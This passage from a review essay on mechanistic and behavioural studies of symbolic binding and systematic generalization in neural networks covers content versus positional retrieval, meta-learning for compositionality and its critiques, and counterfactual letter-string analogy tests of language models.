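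| Text and noise | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Images, then text | 69.5% | 3.3 |
| Images, then text and noise | 83.6% | not given |

The increase from 37.2% to 69.5% overstates what the images contributed, because the networks in the third row had already gone through the noise stage before training on any images. The better comparison is with 57.5%, a difference of 12 points. If the two averages are treated as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 7.6 points, so chance could account for a good part of it. The image networks also had the simpler task and more training overall. A control group with the same extra stages, but with text in place of the images, would show how much the images helped.

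The noise stage is also a weak test of whether varied positions would have the same effect as adding images. Buzeta and colleagues always inserted 100 tokens, so the pairs were further apart but still evenly spaced. In Kawata and colleagues' proof about positional shortcuts, varied spacing weakens the shortcut. Noise of random length would therefore be a stronger comparison for the images.

Buzeta and colleagues state that no training context held more than eight objects, but they also describe text stages with "up to 32 items". The larger number probably refers to the set of item labels, because otherwise the text-only networks would have been trained on the long problems on which they did badly.

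### How the networks changed their method

The researchers applied Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patching test to each network. All four text-only networks retrieved the answer by position, and the noise-trained networks did so in most cases. The networks trained on images mostly used the content of the question, and they kept doing so on text problems after they returned to text.

Further experiments traced how the text-only networks answer. The network matches the question token "green" to "green" in the list and records that it belongs to pair number two. Separately, it matches "triangle" in the statement "the triangle is item B" to "triangle" in the list, records the same number and passes it to item B. It then answers with the item whose number matches the one for "green". It never brings "green" and "triangle" together. Classifiers could read a pair's position from the activations at the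 shape tokens, but not its colour. The networks had not practised using a number for a ninth pair, which explains their poor results on longer lists.

The image-trained networks copy the colour into the activation at the shape, so "triangle" in the list also carries "green". Some then pass "green" along to item B and look for the item marked green. Others first go from "green" to "triangle", then look for the item marked triangle. Blocking attention between the tokens involved in each method lowered accuracy, which supports these accounts.

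Networks differed in which of the two methods they used, depending on the random seed and the image encoder. Buzeta and colleagues ran four seeds with each of three encoders (ResNet-152, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3), for 12 runs in total. They left one ViT run out of the average because its training had diverged. Copying the colour into the shape occurred with all three encoders, so the change of method does not seem to depend on one encoder's design.

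Their explanation is that images make counting positions useless. In the text problems, the colour and shape of the second pair are always third and fourth in the list. In a picture, the green triangle can be anywhere, and its location doesn't help identify the answer. The network must therefore rely on what the objects look like, and it continues to do so when it returns to text.

This is plausible, but images alone evidently don't force a model to bind by content, because location can still serve as a tag in an image. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied Qwen2-VL, a pretrained model that takes images and text. To describe an object, the model first locates it, then uses the location to retrieve its colour and shape. Swapping the location information of two objects in the relevant layers made the model give the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases.

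The image encoder may offer a simpler explanation. It divides a picture into patches and produces one vector for each, so a vector from the middle of a green triangle can contain both the colour and the shape. The encoder has then already bound them, and the network only has to find a vector that contains green. Copying "green" into the activation at "triangle" creates the same kind of combined vector in text. Buzeta and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could do so without images by using text in which a single token stands for "green triangle" and so supplies a combined vector.

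A varied vocabulary was also not enough to stop the text-only networks from learning to count pairs. All four did so, even though the 216 colours and 216 shapes made 46,656 possible pairs, which the networks saw in shuffled order and in lists of different lengths.

### Released models with and without vision

Vision-language models are usually made by training a finished language model further on images and text. Buzeta and colleagues first observed that Qwen3-VL-8B, a released vision-language model, scored 76.0% on a text-only retrieval task, while its language-model counterpart, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.6%. The gap tended to be larger when the question required two steps, such as finding who likes oranges and then where that person lives. The vision versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 also did better than the text versions.

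The patching test gave a matching result. The table shows the strength of retrieval by content divided by the strength of retrieval by position, in the layer where patching had the largest effect.

| Generation | Text model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

All three comparisons go in the expected direction, but two of the differences are small. The text version of Qwen 3, which was not trained on images, has a higher ratio than the vision versions of Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, so other changes between generations can matter as much as vision.

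The same problem affects the comparison within each generation. A vision-language model has had more training than the language model it came from, and that training may include new text, longer contexts and different instructions. The Qwen 3 comparison is also between Qwen3-8B and a version labelled "Instruct", so the final stages of training may differ too. The effect appears in released models as well as toy networks, but these comparisons can't establish that images caused it. Testing that would require two further training runs from the same language model, using the same amount of data, one with images and the other with text descriptions of them.

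### Two meanings of "symbolic"

Buzeta and colleagues call retrieval by content *symbolic binding*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it lexical, a word that does not suit images well. Li and Webb, however, use "symbolic" for a binding ID that does not depend on the tokens. Both usages are reasonable, but the same network can be symbolic under one and not under the other.

Li and Webb's binding task always has two pairs. One tag is an average over questions about the first pair, and the other is an average over questions about the second. They compute the tags with half of the entities and test them on the other half, so the tags can't depend on particular names. But this design can't distinguish a tag for "this pair" from a tag for "first" or "second". Two pairs are also a special case because each is at one end of the list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the positional mechanism to be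 strongest.

Li and Webb's patching test also suggests that binding depends on order. When they patched between prompts that list the same two pairs in opposite orders, the answer shifted toward the other pair's attribute. If the patch had carried the name in the question or a pointer to the answer, the answer would have stayed the same. Of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three mechanisms, only the positional one predicts the shift. Li and Webb present this result as evidence of a symbolic mechanism, but Buzeta and colleagues would count it as evidence of a positional one.

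Others use the words in both ways. Assouel and colleagues call the location tags in Qwen2-VL symbolic because they don't depend on what the object looks like. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) treats binding IDs, the positional mechanism and the order that Dai and colleagues found as parts of one mechanism. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an attention head acts positionally if swapping the tokens at two positions doesn't change how much attention each position receives. Such a head can't follow a token that moves. By this standard, even the text-only networks of Buzeta and colleagues are not entirely positional, because they must find "green" by its content before they can record its number.

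The pair number better fits Yang and colleagues' two requirements, invariance and indirection, because it stays the same whatever the colours and shapes are and points to content stored elsewhere. The image-trained networks instead pass along the colour itself, such as "green", so the signal changes with the token. But their method works for any trained colour and handles longer lists better. A network that binds by number can use only the numbers it has practised. Retrieval by content has no such limit on length, but it would probably have more trouble with a token whose embedding the network has never trained.

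The difference also affects how to interpret a flip rate. Suppose a network answers "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" by finding the earlier "Bob" and copying the next token, as an induction head does, without needing a tag. Because the names average out, its average activations for questions about the first and second pairs would be almost identical, and swapping them would give a flip rate near 0%. So a low flip rate in this task doesn't necessarily mean that a network relies on a shortcut. Some of the drop to 44% that Li and Webb found with full role-token bias could reflect a change to retrieval by content.

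### An experiment to separate the two

No experiment in these papers separates the possibilities in Li and Webb's networks. The new design proposed below combines Gur-Arieh and colleagues' paired prompts with the filler tokens that Dai and colleagues used to vary an entity's position without changing its order. The dashes stand for filler.

```
Alice friendly Bob tall Cleo quiet Dan brave Eve kind Eve
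Bob friendly - - - - Alice quiet Cleo tall Alice
```

The answer is "kind" for the first prompt and "quiet" for the second. Before the network has retrieved an attribute, the experimenter copies the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. In the second prompt, Alice's pair is the second pair but occupies the seventh and eighth positions, so each method predicts a different answer.

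| What the network uses | Answer to the first prompt after the patch |
|---|---|
| The number of the pair | tall |
| The position of the tokens | brave |
| The name in the question | friendly |
| A pointer to the answer | quiet |
| Something the patch doesn't carry | kind |

The network would need training on lists with different numbers of pairs and varied amounts of filler, or the prompts would be unfamiliar to it. The experimenter would also need to average over many prompts with different spacing, because in this example Dan's pair is both second from the end and at the seventh and eighth positions.

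If the result is "tall", that would mean Li and Webb's tag is a pair number. If it is "friendly", that would mean the network retrieves by content. A tag that depends on neither tokens nor order is harder to imagine, because a network has to derive its tags from something in the input. Repeating the experiment with different vocabularies, list lengths and amounts of filler would show which kinds of data diversity lead networks to use each method. Tests on longer lists and new tokens could then check whether each method fails where expected.

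## Behavioural tests of learned rules under small changes

Studies of a network's internals mostly use fixed-format prompts that the network answers correctly, so they leave open how far a learned rule extends. In a behavioural test, the experimenter makes a small change that doesn't affect the rule and checks whether the network's answers still follow it. Such tests also work on commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

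### A new grammar in every training episode

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used varied data to make a network systematic. Their method, *meta-learning for compositionality*, divides training into episodes, each with its own small language in which sequences of made-up words translate into rows of coloured circles. In every language, four words name colours and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The network receives up to 14 worked examples and must translate new instructions.

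Here is part of the language they used to compare the network with people:

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug | Red, green, blue | dax → RED |
| fep | Repeat the colour before it three times | dax fep → RED RED RED |
| blicket | Put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | Swap what comes before it with what comes after it | dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |

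To translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug", one applies "kiki" last. The part before it, "wif blicket dax", gives GREEN RED GREEN, and the part after it, "lug", gives BLUE. Applying "kiki" swaps these two outputs to give BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

All 100,000 training episodes use the same eight words, but the meanings change between episodes. "Dax" may be a colour in one episode and a function in the next, so the weights can't store a lasting meaning for it. The network has to infer each episode's language from the examples, as Todd and colleagues' network did with the elements of groups. After training, the weights stay fixed.

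Lake and Baroni gave the test to 25 people, who had no comparable training. These participants produced exactly the right sequence in 80.7% of cases. The network, a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, did so in 82.4% of cases when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities. The network from the best training run made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. On outputs longer than those in the worked examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

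The network matches people closely partly because of its training. For this version, Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with typical human errors, at about the rate people made them. The match therefore shows that a network can imitate human behaviour on the task, but not that it arrived at the same error rate on its own.

Lake and Baroni also tested meta-learning on SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one test, the training data show "jump" only by itself, and the network then has to carry out longer commands that contain it. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these commands wrong, while the meta-trained network got 0.22% wrong. Lake and Baroni created the meta-learning episodes by shuffling the meanings of existing words, so the improvement didn't require a larger vocabulary.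 The result is good evidence that varying the meanings of words discourages a network from tying a rule to particular words, although the meta-trained network also received worked examples with each question. The meta-trained network got every answer wrong on commands that required longer outputs than any in training.

### New instructions in the same language

Lake and Baroni presented their results as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, dispute this. They tested a version of the network trained only on correct answers, so training on human-like errors can't explain its failures.

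They kept the worked examples but replaced the instruction with 100 randomly generated ones that used the same three functions. They tested each instruction with every way of pairing words with colours. The network was right for every pairing on 51 instructions, for some pairings on 24, and for none on 25.

Suppose "zup" means yellow and appears only by itself in the worked examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas examined instructions of the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The intended answer is three yellow circles followed by red, yellow and red. They found that the network gave this answer in 46% of cases. In another 24%, it grouped the words differently and put a red circle at each end of four yellow ones. The remaining 30% of answers fit no reasonable grouping.

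The network had succeeded on "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", so Goodale and Mascarenhas compare its failure on the version with "dax" to someone understanding one sentence but not another with the same structure. However, the answer to the first instruction is six yellow circles under either grouping and whatever the order of its parts, so the network may have handled the structure no better there than in the "dax" version. This makes the contrast between the two instructions less striking, but it also weakens the original success as evidence that the network learned a rule.

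Accuracy also depended on the colour. The network was right 16% of the time when the word that appeared only by itself meant yellow, and 62% of the time when it meant green. The two colours play the same role in the task, and training had assigned them at random. Training with varied meanings had evidently reduced the network's dependence on particular symbols but not eliminated it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report that Lake suggested in private correspondence that they shuffle the worked examples, in case the failure was specific to one order. Shuffling raised accuracy on this type of instruction from 46% to 64%, and from 16% to 41% for yellow. They interpret the improvement as another sign of fragility, since the order of the examples doesn't affect the rule. Lake and Baroni had also shuffled the examples during training, so the network had already seen many orders.

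However, sensitivity to order is sometimes similar in models and people. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another meta-trained network, which correctly combined rules for pairs of colours and animals that were not in its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Changes to the training mix

In Lake and Baroni's training languages, each function produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. The network could learn words for two to eight repetitions, with accuracy declining toward the upper end, but it couldn't learn a word for nine. Nine circles is more than it ever had to produce in training, so this failure might come from the length of the output. Output length can't explain why it also failed on a word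 for one repetition, which leaves its argument unchanged. For rules outside the two-to-eight range, the network couldn't even copy an answer that was already among the worked examples.

They then trained new networks with different mixes of rules. When they left out rules that produced four circles, the network couldn't reliably learn such a rule at test time, although its training included rules that produced three and five. This failure is more serious than the one on nine because four is within the training range.

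Their other change made all lengths from two to eight equally common, whereas the original data contained many short rules and few long ones. The network then struggled to generalize at all, so a more even distribution does not always help. One possible reason, which Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test, is that the even mix contained fewer combinations to learn from. Lake and Baroni capped outputs at eight circles, so a function that already produces seven or eight leaves almost no room for combining it with another.

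Lake and Baroni had warned that meta-learning would not let a standard network handle episodes unlike those in training. The failures on one and nine repetitions confirm that limit. The network also always failed on 25 instructions, but these failures are harder to explain in this way because the instructions used the same functions and worked examples as the original test.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, raise a different concern, that Lake and Baroni's network might have memorized the combinations of functions in its training languages and learned only to attach the right labels. Lake and Baroni set aside 200 languages to check the network during training, but 179 of them use a combination that also occurs in the training languages, if one ignores which word stands for which colour or function. The concern doesn't extend to the comparison with people,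 because Lake and Baroni excluded the language used in that comparison from training under every relabelling of its words and colours.

Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on each instruction from its own test episodes. In the worst three episodes, it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst one, it tended to confuse the word for "twice" with the word for "three times". The word for "twice" appeared only once in the examples, in an instruction that also contained the word for "three times". A careful reader could have worked out the difference, but the network had to answer immediately, without checking its guess against the examples.

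### Letter strings and rearranged alphabets

Large language models have no special training of this kind, and the debate about them has centred on a different puzzle. If [a b c d] changes to [a b c e], what should [i j k l] change to? Most people answer [i j k m], because the last letter moves one step forward. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students many such problems. GPT-3 did better than the students on most types, and the researchers concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3.

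The ordinary alphabet is very common in text, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023) therefore modified the alphabet and increased the step between letters in *Response*, and GPT-3 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested this more systematically in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They rearranged between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and included the new order in the prompt. For example, if "e" and "m" trade places, "m" comes after "d" and "e" comes after "l". The puzzle then changes [a b c d] to [a b c m], so the answer for [i j k l] is [i j k e].

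On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same across the alphabets, while that of all three GPT models fell. Averaged over the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-3.5 35% and GPT-4 45%. The gap narrowed on harder problems, mainly because people did badly too. With three additional changes at once, such as a reversed order, doubled letters and irrelevant letters in between, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%.

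Lewis and Mitchell's second puzzle is a grid of digits in which the solver has to find the pattern and fill in a missing entry, normally the last one. In separate tests, they either replaced the digits with symbols or moved the blank to another position. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, blank at the end | 71.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
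| Symbols, blank at the end | 70.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Digits, blank moved | 77.1 | 48.0 | 47.7 |

Using new tokens barely changed the models' scores, but moving the blank lowered them by about 33 points. A language model can fill in the last entry just by continuing the text, but it can't do this when the blank is elsewhere. GPT-4 correctly identified the position of the blank in all nine checks, so it probably understood the format. These results are similar to those from small networks, which achieved invariance to tokens and invariance to position separately. The symbol version left out patterns in which the digits count up or down, because symbols have no natural order.

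### Counting, code and children

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to critics of their 2023 study in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argue that a rearranged alphabet adds a second task, because the solver has to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar list, which requires counting. Language models were known to count badly, so a model could understand the analogy and still name the wrong letter.

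They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run computer code. Without being told to, it used the code mainly to look up the positions of letters, and its accuracy was no longer significantly different from people's. It made 50 errors on 120 problems, an accuracy of about 58%. Of those errors, 46% followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. For instance, if the intended rule was to sort the letters, GPT-4 might instead swap the second and fourth.

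GPT-4 with code and GPT-4 without it differed in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned through the problem in several steps, so part of the improvement may have come from that reasoning. Some evidence suggests that the code itself also mattered. On one type of problem, GPT-4 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, and that was the only attempt in which it used code to measure the step between letters.

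In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) used short strings and simple rules so that children aged seven to nine could take part. Everyone solved the same kinds of problems with the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The models received the Greek letters as names, such as "alpha". The table shows average accuracy in percent.

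| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models did at least slightly better than the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than them with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which symbol came before or after another. Claude 3.5 answered about equally well in all three alphabets, so trouble identifying neighbours doesn't explain its drop on the analogies. Llama did badly with symbols on both tasks, which fits Webb and colleagues' explanation.

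When Stevenson and colleagues tested one rule at a time, the models could repeat letters or symbols in any alphabet. Their failures came from rules about order, such as moving one step back or two steps forward. Repetition, ABA and ABB depend only on whether tokens are the same, whereas "next" and "previous" depend on a sequence, which the model must infer from the prompt when the alphabet is new. Yang and colleagues found their circuit for sameness in other models of the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, so a model may well have an abstract mechanism for one relation and still fail this test.

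### Newer models and related puzzles

These scores come from models released between 2022 and 2024 and may not hold for current models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tests two small open models on three-letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. With two examples in the prompt, both largely solved the rule that moves the last letter one step forward. The rule that moves the first letter one step back was harder. On that rule, one model, from the Gemma family, always got the unchanged last letter right but got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time. It seems to have identified which letter to leave unchanged but made errors in computing the new one.

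In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models that reason at length before answering. They used ConceptARC, 480 puzzles in which the solver has to infer how one grid of coloured cells turns into another. The puzzles are simpler versions of the kind in ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark on which such models have exceeded human accuracy. When the models received the grids as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and Claude Sonnet 4 60%. People, who saw the grids as images, solved 73%.

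Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them by their number codes and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but the codes are arbitrary labels for colours, so a different numbering could break it. The models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the answer followed from the stated rule, so the rules were probably not just explanations added afterwards.

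The pattern reversed when the puzzles were presented as images. Without extra tools, none of the three models solved more than 7% of the puzzles, but a substantial share of their rules captured the intended idea. The models often made other mistakes, such as getting the size of the grid wrong. The share of puzzles solved could therefore overstate or understate a model's ability to abstract, depending on the format.

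*ARCANA* (Chen and Wang, 2026) suggests that the problem persists. The benchmark tests analogies between situations that look very different but share a structure. People solved them reliably, but a range of language models did clearly worse. Prompting models to reconsider their first interpretation solved several puzzles that direct prompting had not. This required no new training, so some of the failures may have come from how the models approached the puzzles.

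GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turns school mathematics questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. The models tested did worse when only the numbers changed, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%. But new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model had memorized the original question. The irrelevant clause is also an ambiguous test, because people often assume that every fact in a school problem is relevant. These results, too, describe the models of 2024. A fair repetition would keep the arithmetic equally hard and test people on the same altered questions.

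### What researchers conclude from the failures

Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that networks without built-in symbolic constraints neither behave systematically nor explain why minds are systematic. Woydt and colleagues agree that networks have not yet learned systematic composition, but expect that training could produce the necessary symbolic representations. They regard the circuits already found in language models as a step towards this. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the language models they tested could not build a representation of a new alphabet while solving a problem. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reviews this research and interprets the trouble with new alphabets as a weakness in retrieving, abstracting and re-describing what the model knows.

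A network may also have a general mechanism and a shortcut at the same time. Wu and colleagues' network is a clear example, since it kept its first-line shortcut after learning to follow chains of assignments. If this is common, failures should be concentrated on inputs where the shortcut and the general mechanism give different answers. Beger and colleagues found a mixture of intended and unintended rules, which would fit this account, though they did not examine the models' internals.

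Webb and colleagues give more weight to limits outside the reasoning itself. They point out that thinking consists of several processes that can fail separately, and that people's ability to draw analogies also varies greatly with expertise. A model that can't count may fail an analogy for the same kind of reason as a child who doesn't know the words in it. People also did badly on Lewis and Mitchell's hardest letter problems, which partly supports this view. But this view doesn't explain why children did equally well with letters and symbols while the models did not.

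The comparison between Lake and Baroni's network and people is incomplete, because nobody in the original experiment attempted the new instructions that Goodale and Mascarenhas gave the network. The participants made mistakes on about a fifth of the original instructions, often by translating each word into one circle or by keeping the colours in the order of the words. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network on the new instructions, and that people who had learned words for three and five repetitions would have no trouble with four. This is plausible and would be easy to check.

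Lake and Webb, who have both taken part in these disputes, co-wrote a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* with Griffiths and colleagues. They argue that symbol-like behaviour is no longer good evidence that the mind itself uses symbols, because neural networks now show much of it too, but that symbolic systems are still useful for describing the problems minds have to solve. On this view, a network could follow a rule closely without representing it as a rule, and occasional failures would not be surprising. Goodale and Mascarenhas would reply that this leaves open Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question of why systematic behaviour occurs at all.

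### Why behaviour can't settle the question

Passing a behavioural test does not prove that a system has learned a rule, as a simple example from Goodale and Mascarenhas shows. A language with two names, a and b, and one relation, R, has four possible sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stored all four as a list would pass every behavioural test without representing the names or the relation separately. Such a list is less practical for larger tests, but other shortcuts can still work. In Li and Webb's reversed-role test, for example, a network could have succeeded by matching tokens from the same half of the vocabulary.

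Lake and Baroni also measured how well different models predicted people's answers, including the errors. A conventional symbolic program with the grammar built in, which made human-like mistakes at a certain rate, predicted the answers about as well as the meta-trained network did, with log-likelihoods of −357.2 and −358.1 respectively (closer to zero is better). The two models work in entirely different ways, but people's answers on this test give almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

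A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have assigned the right roles and then looked up the wrong letter, or it may never have identified the rule. Controls for counting, memory and format can narrow the possibilities. The pattern of errors can also help, as when the Gemma model kept the right letter and changed the other one incorrectly. But each control is another behavioural test, which a model might pass or fail for reasons unrelated to what the control is meant to check.

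Several of these researchers therefore call for evidence about models' internal workings. Webb and colleagues ended their reply by asking for studies of the mechanisms behind analogical reasoning. Woydt and colleagues accept either an inspection of a network's representations or very thorough testing outside the training distribution. For the digit grids, *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that researchers need to state how a model's performance relates to human reasoning before comparing the model with people. One option is to test whether the model's internal representations encode the structure of the analogy.

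The patching studies of letter strings don't yet explain the failures. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* traces the stages only on ordinary-alphabet prompts that the models answered correctly. A more informative experiment would use an open model that solves a problem in that alphabet but fails the same problem in a rearranged one. The experimenter would patch the activations that carry the rule from the successful prompt into the failed one. If the answer became correct, the model had probably failed to identify the rule. If it stayed wrong, the experimenter could supply the position of the right letter, and a correct answer would then suggest that the lookup had failed. Lake and Baroni's network is small and public, so a similar experiment could compare the instructions it always gets right with the 25 it always gets wrong.
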